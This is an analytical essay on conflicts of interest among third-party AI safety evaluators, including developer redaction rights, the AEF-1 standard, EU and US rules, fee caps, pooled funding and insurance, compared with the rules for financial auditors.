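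The older professions mostly worry about an interest in the organisation under review, but an interest in a competitor matters too, which is why American heart guidelines count ties to the maker of a competing drug. Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, could gain if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI or if confidential details leaked. Small investors often have no control over a company, and Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any over Goodfire.

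OpenAI may have more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's owners might still want to keep a possible buyer interested. The influence of the two companies may not cancel out. FDA advisers with ties to several competing drug companies showed no bias in their votes, but they were voting on a product, whereas Goodfire is itself a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying.

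OpenAI has said fairly openly that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work does not require independence, just as an accountant on a company's payroll does not need to be independent. The difficulty is that it was announced alongside three assessments meant to inform the public. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

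### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately seeking considerable control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work.

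Companies' fear of disclosure is reasonable, since a description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor months. But one person told Reuters that the facts a company most wants to protect can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risk. Evaluators have faced this conflict for some time. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval of the text.

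The agreements that evaluators have described since then are better than that, though still restrictive.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| What the developer can ask to remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
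| What the evaluator can reveal about removals | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |
| Another limit | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses | No use of what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

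METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gap is but have to trust METR about the rest. If they doubt METR's independence, they have little evidence to check its conclusions against, so the redactions make all of METR's other conflicts more serious.

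Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. This is useful if the committee acts on the report, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

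Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix a problem before publication. Such a delay is normal practice for security flaws, where it protects the public. But if an assessor finds that the company misjudged a risk, there may be nothing to fix, and the delay mainly helps the company prepare its response.

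A financial auditor also keeps most of the client's papers confidential, but has much more leverage than an AI safety evaluator, because a listed company needs a clean audit opinion, while an AI developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator thinks of it.

### The argument over working inside

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer embed a team of outsiders and give them continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how models are trained as well as the finished product. He argued that nobody could verify a promise to slow down without such people, and pointed to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic adds that it cannot publish some safety information because doing so would help criminals or competitors, so somebody outside the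 company should see that information and report what it means.

METR's findings are the best support for this. An evaluator who had read only Anthropic's public report would not have known how close the company's private estimate was to two.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that evaluators need more than documents. He says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors most need access to people. But he thinks Amodei's plan is naive, because auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see employees as friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".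 Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political motives to decide what gets redacted.

The banking precedent supports both sides. Supervisors who work inside banks see things that no published account contains. But after the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its work, and in 2009 he found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors had legal powers and a public employer, and METR has neither at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check when Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

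Familiarity also began long before anyone got an office badge. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Keeping METR out of Anthropic's offices would not end those friendships and would only reduce what METR knows.

On balance, the early evidence favours embedding, because METR learned something important and published a conclusion that differed from the company's. But 11 weeks is too short to test Chiodo's warning, since the rotation rules for auditors assume that familiarity takes years to develop. OpenAI has not yet tried what Amodei described. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't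 be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Few clients, few experts and access by invitation

Most of these conflicts would be familiar to an auditor or a doctor. The free tokens resemble a drug company's gifts, and audit firms have rules for the same kind of discussions about jobs. Three circumstances make these conflicts harder to manage in AI.

An audit firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Between October 2025 and November 2026 METR published eight reviews, tests or assessments of Anthropic's models, reports and monitoring. METR's fee dependence is zero by the accountants' measure, yet losing Anthropic would end a large part of its work. Reuters reports that the companies also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same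 time. That would protect secrets but leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

The people who can evaluate AI safety are also the people developers want to hire. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. If he is right, evaluators will have to recruit heavily from the companies they judge, and those companies can usually pay much more. A medical guideline panel can look outside its field for a chair, but this is less promising for AI safety, because an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask.

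The developer's power to withdraw access is the hardest conflict to deal with, because it can influence an evaluator without anyone mentioning it. There is some evidence that METR has not given in to this pressure. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Three months later Anthropic gave METR its longest period of access yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, though a company that wants outsiders to believe its evaluators also has a reason to tolerate criticism. But outsiders see reports only from evaluators who were given access, not from organisations that a developer never invited or quietly stopped inviting.

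## The rules written so far for AI evaluators

Most conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators are less than two years old, and evaluators wrote many of them. The most detailed is AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Governments have begun to require or encourage outside evaluation, but have said much less about which ties should disqualify an evaluator.

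### AEF-1

The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its main provisions on independence are in section 2:

- Under section 2.2, the developer of the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest.
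- Section 2.4 requires them to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This includes any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Section 2.2 is a narrow ban, because a developer that supplied 40 per cent of an evaluator's income might influence it greatly without controlling it. An auditor, by contrast, loses independence by owning a single share in a client. Sections 2.3 and 2.4 rely on disclosure, which lets readers judge the evaluator for themselves. But a reader who distrusts METR's report on Anthropic cannot commission another one, because only Anthropic can give a second evaluator access.

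The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, set stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside developers' offices. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, and should keep full editorial control. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would continue even if a developer were displeased.

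More than 100 people had signed the letter when it was published, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not bind their organisations.

Some current arrangements would not meet the letter's conditions. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like significant commercial business. The letter would also limit redactions to a few critical interests, such as intellectual property, security and privacy, and put a time limit on the redaction process, but METR's agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR began that work in August, before the letter appeared, but the difference shows how far a developer's terms can fall short of what evaluators say they need.

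In its letter, the forum cites AEF-1 as an example of conditions that should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and links to early uses of the standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The forum does not claim to have solved enforcement, and for now evaluators complete the checklist themselves. In that respect AEF-1 is closer to the form that medical authors send to a journal than to the PCAOB's rules for auditors, though medical authors also face an editor who can reject the paper.

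### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

People involved in the AEF-1 standard pointed Bak-Coleman to it after his first article on evaluators' funding. He read it and was not reassured. In his second article, published on 3 December 2026, he complains that AEF-1 has 39 references, about a third of them to its authors' own work, but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. He points out that the medical journals' policy takes about a page.

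Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a story about two rag dolls. Raggedy Andy and his sister Ann help to found an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears losing future invitations if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

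The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is clearly relevant, so Andy would have to disclose it. METR did disclose that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic, although the checklist did not ask for this. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide for themselves what is relevant, which people do badly when their own interests are at stake. Bak-Coleman's points are therefore fairer as criticisms of the checklist than of the standard as a whole.

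His first criticism is that the question about employment covers only people who hold both jobs at once. It misses someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or has a job offer from it. He notes that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. This criticism is hard to rebut, because a question about past jobs and current negotiations would add perhaps two lines to the checklist, and an evaluator could answer it with facts, without judging whether the tie was a conflict.

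He is also right about competitors. Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic without breaking that section. If OpenAI held shares in the group, section 2.4 would require the group to disclose them. The standard is inconsistent, since its question about employment does cover direct competitors. That is evidently because a rival's employee might be biased, and the same reason applies more strongly to a rival that controls the whole organisation.

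The criticism about families is only partly convincing. Among relatives' shareholdings, AEF-1 singles out those held directly by an evaluator's spouse, "spousal equivalent" or dependants. The SEC calls the same group an auditor's immediate family and bans their investments in a client. A sister's small shareholding would not normally disqualify an auditor either, but her job might, because the SEC's rules also cover certain senior or accounting positions held at the client by an auditor's parents, siblings and adult children. Andy probably could not audit Ann's company, because of her position there rather than her shares. AEF-1 could adopt the accountants' rule on relatives' jobs almost unchanged.

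Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access. A rule could deal with undisclosed stakes by requiring evaluators, who know who their large donors are, to ask them about investments in AI companies before accepting their money. Disclosure can do little about the hope of future access, because every evaluator of frontier models has it and readers already know that. The forum's letter does propose protection from retaliation, but a developer that stops inviting an evaluator can always give another reason.

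### What evaluators promise

Because AEF-1 lets evaluators write their own policies, the details vary. They disagree most about whether to charge developers for their work.

METR refuses payment. Apollo Research generally insists on it, at a fair market rate, on the grounds that evaluators deserve proper pay and that other industries work this way. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

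1. Apollo accepts no work for which the pay depends on the result.
2. It accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. It removes from an evaluation anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation concerned.
4. It accepts no work that would misrepresent its research.

The first two rules would suit an audit firm. The second is sensible because a general grant, with no fixed price or agreed product, can easily become a reward for being agreeable. A fee for defined work is easier to check against what others charge. But a client can still take its next contract elsewhere, and the published rules don't limit the share of Apollo's income that may come from one developer. They also contain nothing about past jobs, relatives, or selling software to a company that Apollo evaluates.

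Transluce takes a position between these two. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, permits paid evaluations if both Transluce and the developer disclose the payment. Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations by that date. It will not accept money that gives a funder editorial control or puts a subject off limits. As an organisation, it holds no shares in AI developers. At a minimum, it excludes people from evaluations of a developer if they work there or have a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. The policy does not define "significant".

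The policy also gives the most useful funding figures any evaluator has published. In 2025 Transluce received nothing from AI companies, but donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32 per cent of its revenue, and donations from those of OpenAI employees made up 6 per cent. None of these donations had conditions on their use.

If one client supplied 32 per cent of an auditor's fees, that share would be more than twice IESBA's threshold for listed companies. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's employees decide individually whom to support, so they could not cut off the money as easily as a single client could, and some may want Anthropic's critics to do well. But many of these employees probably own shares in Anthropic, and Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A harsh report on OpenAI could please Transluce's largest known group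 of donors in the industry, and a sceptic at OpenAI could reasonably point this out.

When Transluce publishes findings about a system, its rules require it to disclose any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or the staff of either. This is stricter than asking only who paid for the evaluation. The policy still leaves a gap because it counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A founder who left last year with a fortune in shares would not count, nor would an outside investor. Bak-Coleman is mostly concerned about investors of this kind.

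All three groups could break their own policies without a formal penalty from anyone outside. Publishing a policy still helps, because a journalist or a rival can compare it with what the group does. Transluce's 32 per cent figure is public only because its policy required the group to calculate it.

### What developers promise

Developers have also published conditions for the evaluators they invite. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they are evaluating. The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols could make an evaluation more trustworthy by protecting readers from an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer. They could instead be there to protect the developer from an evaluator who might take its secrets to a rival, which would not make the evaluation more trustworthy.

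These conditions have the same weakness as a code of ethics for auditors written by the companies they audit. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides whether it is independent enough and can waive its own condition. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outsiders they have selected. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), an essay for the website Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

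The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sometimes uses "independence" in another sense. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* suggests that outside assessments can add "methodological independence", as well as confirm a company's claims and supply expertise it lacks. A second team that uses different methods may well catch a mistake that the first team missed, even if it has ties to the company that would stop an auditor from calling it independent.

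Independence also accomplishes little on its own. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This could make conflicts easier to detect, since an evaluator who has to say whether a stated claim is true has less room to be vague than one who writes a general review.

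### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" these models may create. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers who sign its chapter on safety agree to test their models themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test them too.

The developer chooses the evaluator. The code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic in such a small field, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

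The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, is now working out what "independent" means. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office wants a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it wants them to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. "Influence" is much broader than the "control" in AEF-1, so an evaluator that depended on one developer for most of its income could meet section 2.2 of AEF-1 and still get a poor score from the AI Office.

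When evaluators are scarce, a score is more useful than a pass or fail because the office could accept the work of a group with some ties but give it less weight. But a score would also let an excellent technical record make up for a financial tie, unless the office sets a minimum for each. Accountancy's rules do not allow that trade-off.

The organisations at the workshop had to show experience of evaluating such models, so some that commented on the scoring system may later be scored under it. Among other things, they asked the Commission to clarify the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Commission would have struggled to write the criteria without their expertise. In October it published a report on the discussion, which it describes as its current view and subject to change.

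The EU has the strongest powers to punish, but they apply to developers, not evaluators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. Choosing an evaluator with close ties to the developer would not automatically lead to a fine, because the code is voluntary and the developer can try to show by other means that it has assessed the risks. The evaluator would mainly risk losing work.

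### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). American securities law also began by requiring an "independent" accountant, and the detailed rules came later. Illinois has until 2028 to make clear how strictly it will interpret "independent". If it waits for a scandal, as Congress did before restricting the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients, audit firms will already have businesses to defend against stricter rules.

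The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response to them. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

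Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of audit and would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but the claim can be checked against later events. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. One of them is Goodfire, even though Anthropic has invested in it.

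Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope for its assessment and then reports favourably on the same controls. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would bar a financial auditor from several versions of this arrangement. Under the accord, no comparable rule stops an AI auditor from doing this. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and submit to independent review of the quality of their work.

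The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to fine a company for choosing a friendly auditor. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor might break the general law against deceiving consumers, but that would be hard to prove while "independent" has no agreed meaning.

### Attempts to form a profession

Auditors and doctors face discipline partly because they belong to a profession that can expel them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American one, considered in *Going pro?* (2025) whether people who check AI systems should form a profession too. CDT belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, but Bak-Coleman lists it as an exception to the pattern of funding and staffing he criticises.

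The British government has taken up the idea in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which set out a plan to bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills the work requires. These could become the basis for certifying individuals. The plan covers "AI assurance", which is much broader than testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and includes checking whether a company's recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

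Certification first has to overcome a technical problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and reports little agreement about the main risks. An examination board would struggle to test candidates on methods that experts still dispute and that may be out of date within a year. Rules of conduct can be written before these disputes are settled. For example, a rule can bar evaluators from owning shares in a developer whose AI system they test, even if experts disagree about how to measure that system's ability to deceive.

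Losing a voluntary certificate would be a weak sanction at first, as it is for financial planners, because developers could still hire the evaluator. Losing it would matter much more if a law or an insurer required it. Certifying individuals also does little about an organisation's conflicts. A scheme could discipline an evaluator for hiding talks about a job, but could not easily do so for working at a group whose donors own shares in the developer.

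A quicker route is for accountants to extend their existing work to AI. Desai reports that the AICPA has announced a joint service with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The service combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as data security, with AIUC's quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The AICPA's code already requires accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations to be independent of the client, and a state board can take away their licences.

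This brings discipline to part of the work, but the accountants' expertise is in controls and evidence, and the technical tests come from people outside their profession. One of AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer, is still on its board, and advised Transluce when it began. There is no sign that these ties have affected anyone's work, but they show how quickly an attempt to bring in a separate profession leads back to the same small group of people.

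### AI and audit rules compared

The table sets the rules for auditors of listed companies beside those for AI evaluators. "Forum" means AEF-1 and the forum's open letter.

| Subject | Auditors of listed companies | Forum | Evaluators' own policies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | No direct investment in a client by the firm, the audit team or their immediate families | Developer may not control evaluator; disclosure of certain shareholdings | Apollo and Transluce remove people with a financial interest, which Transluce limits to "significant" ones | EU: no financial influence by the developer. Accord: undefined |
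| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Letter rejects it | Apollo refuses it | Accord: undefined |
| Side services | US law bans a list of services | Letter rejects other significant business with the developer | Apollo refuses grants and investments outside its contracts; Transluce discloses paid evaluations | Accord: undefined |
| Fee share | IESBA: outside review, then resignation, if one client stays above 15% | Letter sets no percentage | Transluce publishes the share of revenue from developers and their staff | EU: developing criteria for financial independence |
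| Cooling-off | US: one year before a former auditor takes a top finance job, or the client must change firms | Checklist covers only jobs held at the same time | None in Apollo's or Transluce's published rules | Accord: undefined |
| Inspection | PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year | Evaluator completes a checklist | None by an outside body | EU: plans to score evaluators |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension or a bar from audits | Letter calls for enforcement but sets no penalty | Removal from an evaluation | EU: fines for developers that break the AI Act. Accord: none |

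## Which professional mechanisms could work for AI evaluators

AI evaluation may lack the conditions that auditors' rules depend on, and without them a rule copied from accountancy may achieve very little. An audit firm that loses its independence can resign because another firm can take over. Audit firms also have some power over their clients because the law requires those clients to have an audit. The PCAOB can inspect audit firms because it has a legal right to see their files.

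In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for adapting these rules to AI. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. These staff know the work well, but they have an interest in rules their own organisations can meet.

### Disclosure, bans and waiting periods

Disclosure works when the person who learns of an interest can act on it. AI evaluators can easily disclose their donors, shareholdings and past employers. Readers of their reports can do little with this information because they cannot send in another evaluator, but an official who licenses evaluators could do much more.

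A bill before the US Congress would create such an official. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety rules. The largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether those rules are good enough. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it would also have to report where its money comes from.

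A ban works when people can give up the forbidden interest and enough experts never had it. Banning side services meets both conditions, since a developer can easily buy consulting from a firm that does not evaluate it. Banning shareholdings is harder because many experts own shares in AI developers where they used to work and often cannot sell them quickly while the companies are still private.

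Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no direct shares in the developer they audit, while other team members need only disclose theirs. This is much looser than the rule for auditors of company accounts, and a specialist with a large shareholding could still run the most important test. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor could act as a front for such a person, and suggest making the lead auditor sign the findings. Signing makes the lead auditor answerable for the report, but they may not understand the test well enough to notice a bias. It would be safer to let shareholders run tests only if someone without shares can repeat them.

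A ban also has to cover shares in competitors. The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. That rule would not stop OpenAI from hiring Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested. The bill's test for licensed verifiers, which requires independence from the whole AI industry, might prevent such an arrangement.

Waiting periods are practical only if enough other people can do the work in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If a long waiting period would exclude too many of them, they suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise if the audit report names these people and describes what they did.

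Staff moves from evaluators to developers need a different rule from the one in auditing. A company that hires its former auditor too soon loses its audit firm, but a developer that does not have to use an evaluator might be glad to lose a critical one. Contracts that forbid such moves are generally unenforceable in California, where many of these organisations are based. A law like the one restricting such moves by American bank examiners would work better. In the meantime, evaluation organisations can take staff off work on a developer as soon as they start job talks with it, which requires no new law and hardly any money.

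### A fee cap in numbers

A cap on the share of fees from one client works only if the market has enough clients. Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year, $5 million of it from one developer. That is 25 per cent of its income, well above IESBA's 15 per cent threshold for auditors of listed companies. To get down to 15 per cent while keeping the $5 million, the evaluator would have to earn about $13.3 million more elsewhere, bringing its total income to about $33.3 million. It could instead cut its work for the developer to about $2.6 million and keep the other $15 million.

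An evaluator paid only by frontier developers may be unable to comply. If six developers pay equal fees, each supplies 16.7 per cent of the evaluator's income, which is over the limit. The evaluator needs at least seven developers, each supplying 14.3 per cent if they pay equally. Only six companies have agreed to the White House's deadline for hiring auditors, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker.

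| Cap | Total income needed to keep a $5 million client | Fewest developers paying equal fees, with no other income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | 10 |
| 15% | $33.3 million | 7 |
| 20% | $25 million | 5 |
| 25% | $20 million | 4 |
| 30% | $16.7 million | 4 |

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold than 10 or 15 per cent. A 25 per cent cap would let the evaluator in the example carry on as before. But it would be no less dependent, because losing a quarter of its income would probably still force it to dismiss staff.

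Income from other clients would help more. An evaluator paid $5 million by each of six developers needs only $3.3 million from other clients to meet the 15 per cent cap, though one with three such developers needs $18.3 million. Banks and hospitals that want the AI they buy tested could provide some of this income. The cap would also favour large consulting firms such as Accenture, unless it applied to the team or office doing the work as well as to the whole firm.

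A cap on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one source should count income according to who can withdraw it. If developers paid into a common fund and the fund paid the evaluator, all the evaluator's income could come from the fund. A literal cap would forbid this, even though no developer could cut off the money. The cap should cover large donations as well as fees, since a donor can stop giving.

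IESBA's rule requires an outside review before it requires an auditor to resign. In AI, the outside reviewer would need to see the developer's confidential evidence, so the developer would have to agree in advance or a law would have to require it. A cap on income also cannot measure how much an evaluator depends on a developer for access.

### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

A fee cap does not stop a developer from hiring the most lenient evaluator it can find. In Gujarat, factories had to accept auditors assigned by lottery. Nobody can yet make an AI developer do the same, and a lottery among only three or four evaluators would provide little randomness.

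The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right of access to the records, systems and staff they need, and developers that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day. But each developer would still choose its own licensed verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a key design flaw because verifiers would have a financial incentive that might clash with high safety standards. It finds the same flaw in similar schemes. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court. A California bill that offered developers more protection failed this year.

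The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the federal bill for using the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists. Competition could well produce better tests, but verifiers would be competing for the developers' business. When S&P began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, its ratings rose most where it stood to earn the most.

Standard contracts would be an easier first step. Evaluators now negotiate their own terms with each developer, so a developer can look for an evaluator that will accept less access or give the developer more control over publication. Brundage and colleagues want common terms on access, independence and reporting. They also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer withholds evidence without good reason, as financial auditors can. Developers and evaluators could adopt such terms now, although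 developers would still choose their evaluators.

#### A common fund

The simplest way to let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators is to have them pay into a fund that hires the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each top company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would contribute between $60 million and $300 million. Even the lower total is nearly as much as METR recently raised in six months, so it would make a large difference to the field.

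The fund would choose the evaluators, pay them and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run it, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together.

The plan's main weakness is that, if contributions are voluntary, companies can threaten to leave when the fund hires evaluators they dislike, and the fund's managers may learn to avoid such evaluators. To prevent this, Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent administrator that listens to civil society as well as to companies, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Their answer is convincing only if a law makes the contributions compulsory, like the PCAOB's fees.

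A compulsory charge could also vary with risk. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based largely on the computing power used. A similar fee could pay for evaluations, and a developer could not reduce it by complaining about an evaluator. The fund would also need a legal right of access to developers for the people it hires, because funding alone would not provide it.

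#### Insurance

AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk if they accepted a flattering assessment.

The Institute for Law & AI adds an argument based on fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit and may not bother. An insurer that covers most of the street gets much more of the benefit and has more reason to require fire-resistant houses. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise gain from a safety method that no single developer would pay to develop.

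The strongest objection is that insurers may not know enough to do this. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers are also trying to avoid AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

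Supporters can reply that insurers of frontier developers would have only a few customers, and could refuse to cover one that did not let evaluators in. If the law required insurance, the developer would have to let them in or stop work. This would help evaluators get access, but insurers would still find it hard to set premiums, because nobody has reliable data on how often an AI system will cause a disaster. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to ordinary risks from using AI, and less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

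A very large disaster could also bankrupt the insurer, which limits how much it can lose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to bring in more money. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. They would still need someone to assess the risk. If the developer paid the assessor, the assessor would have the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by the company whose bonds it rates.

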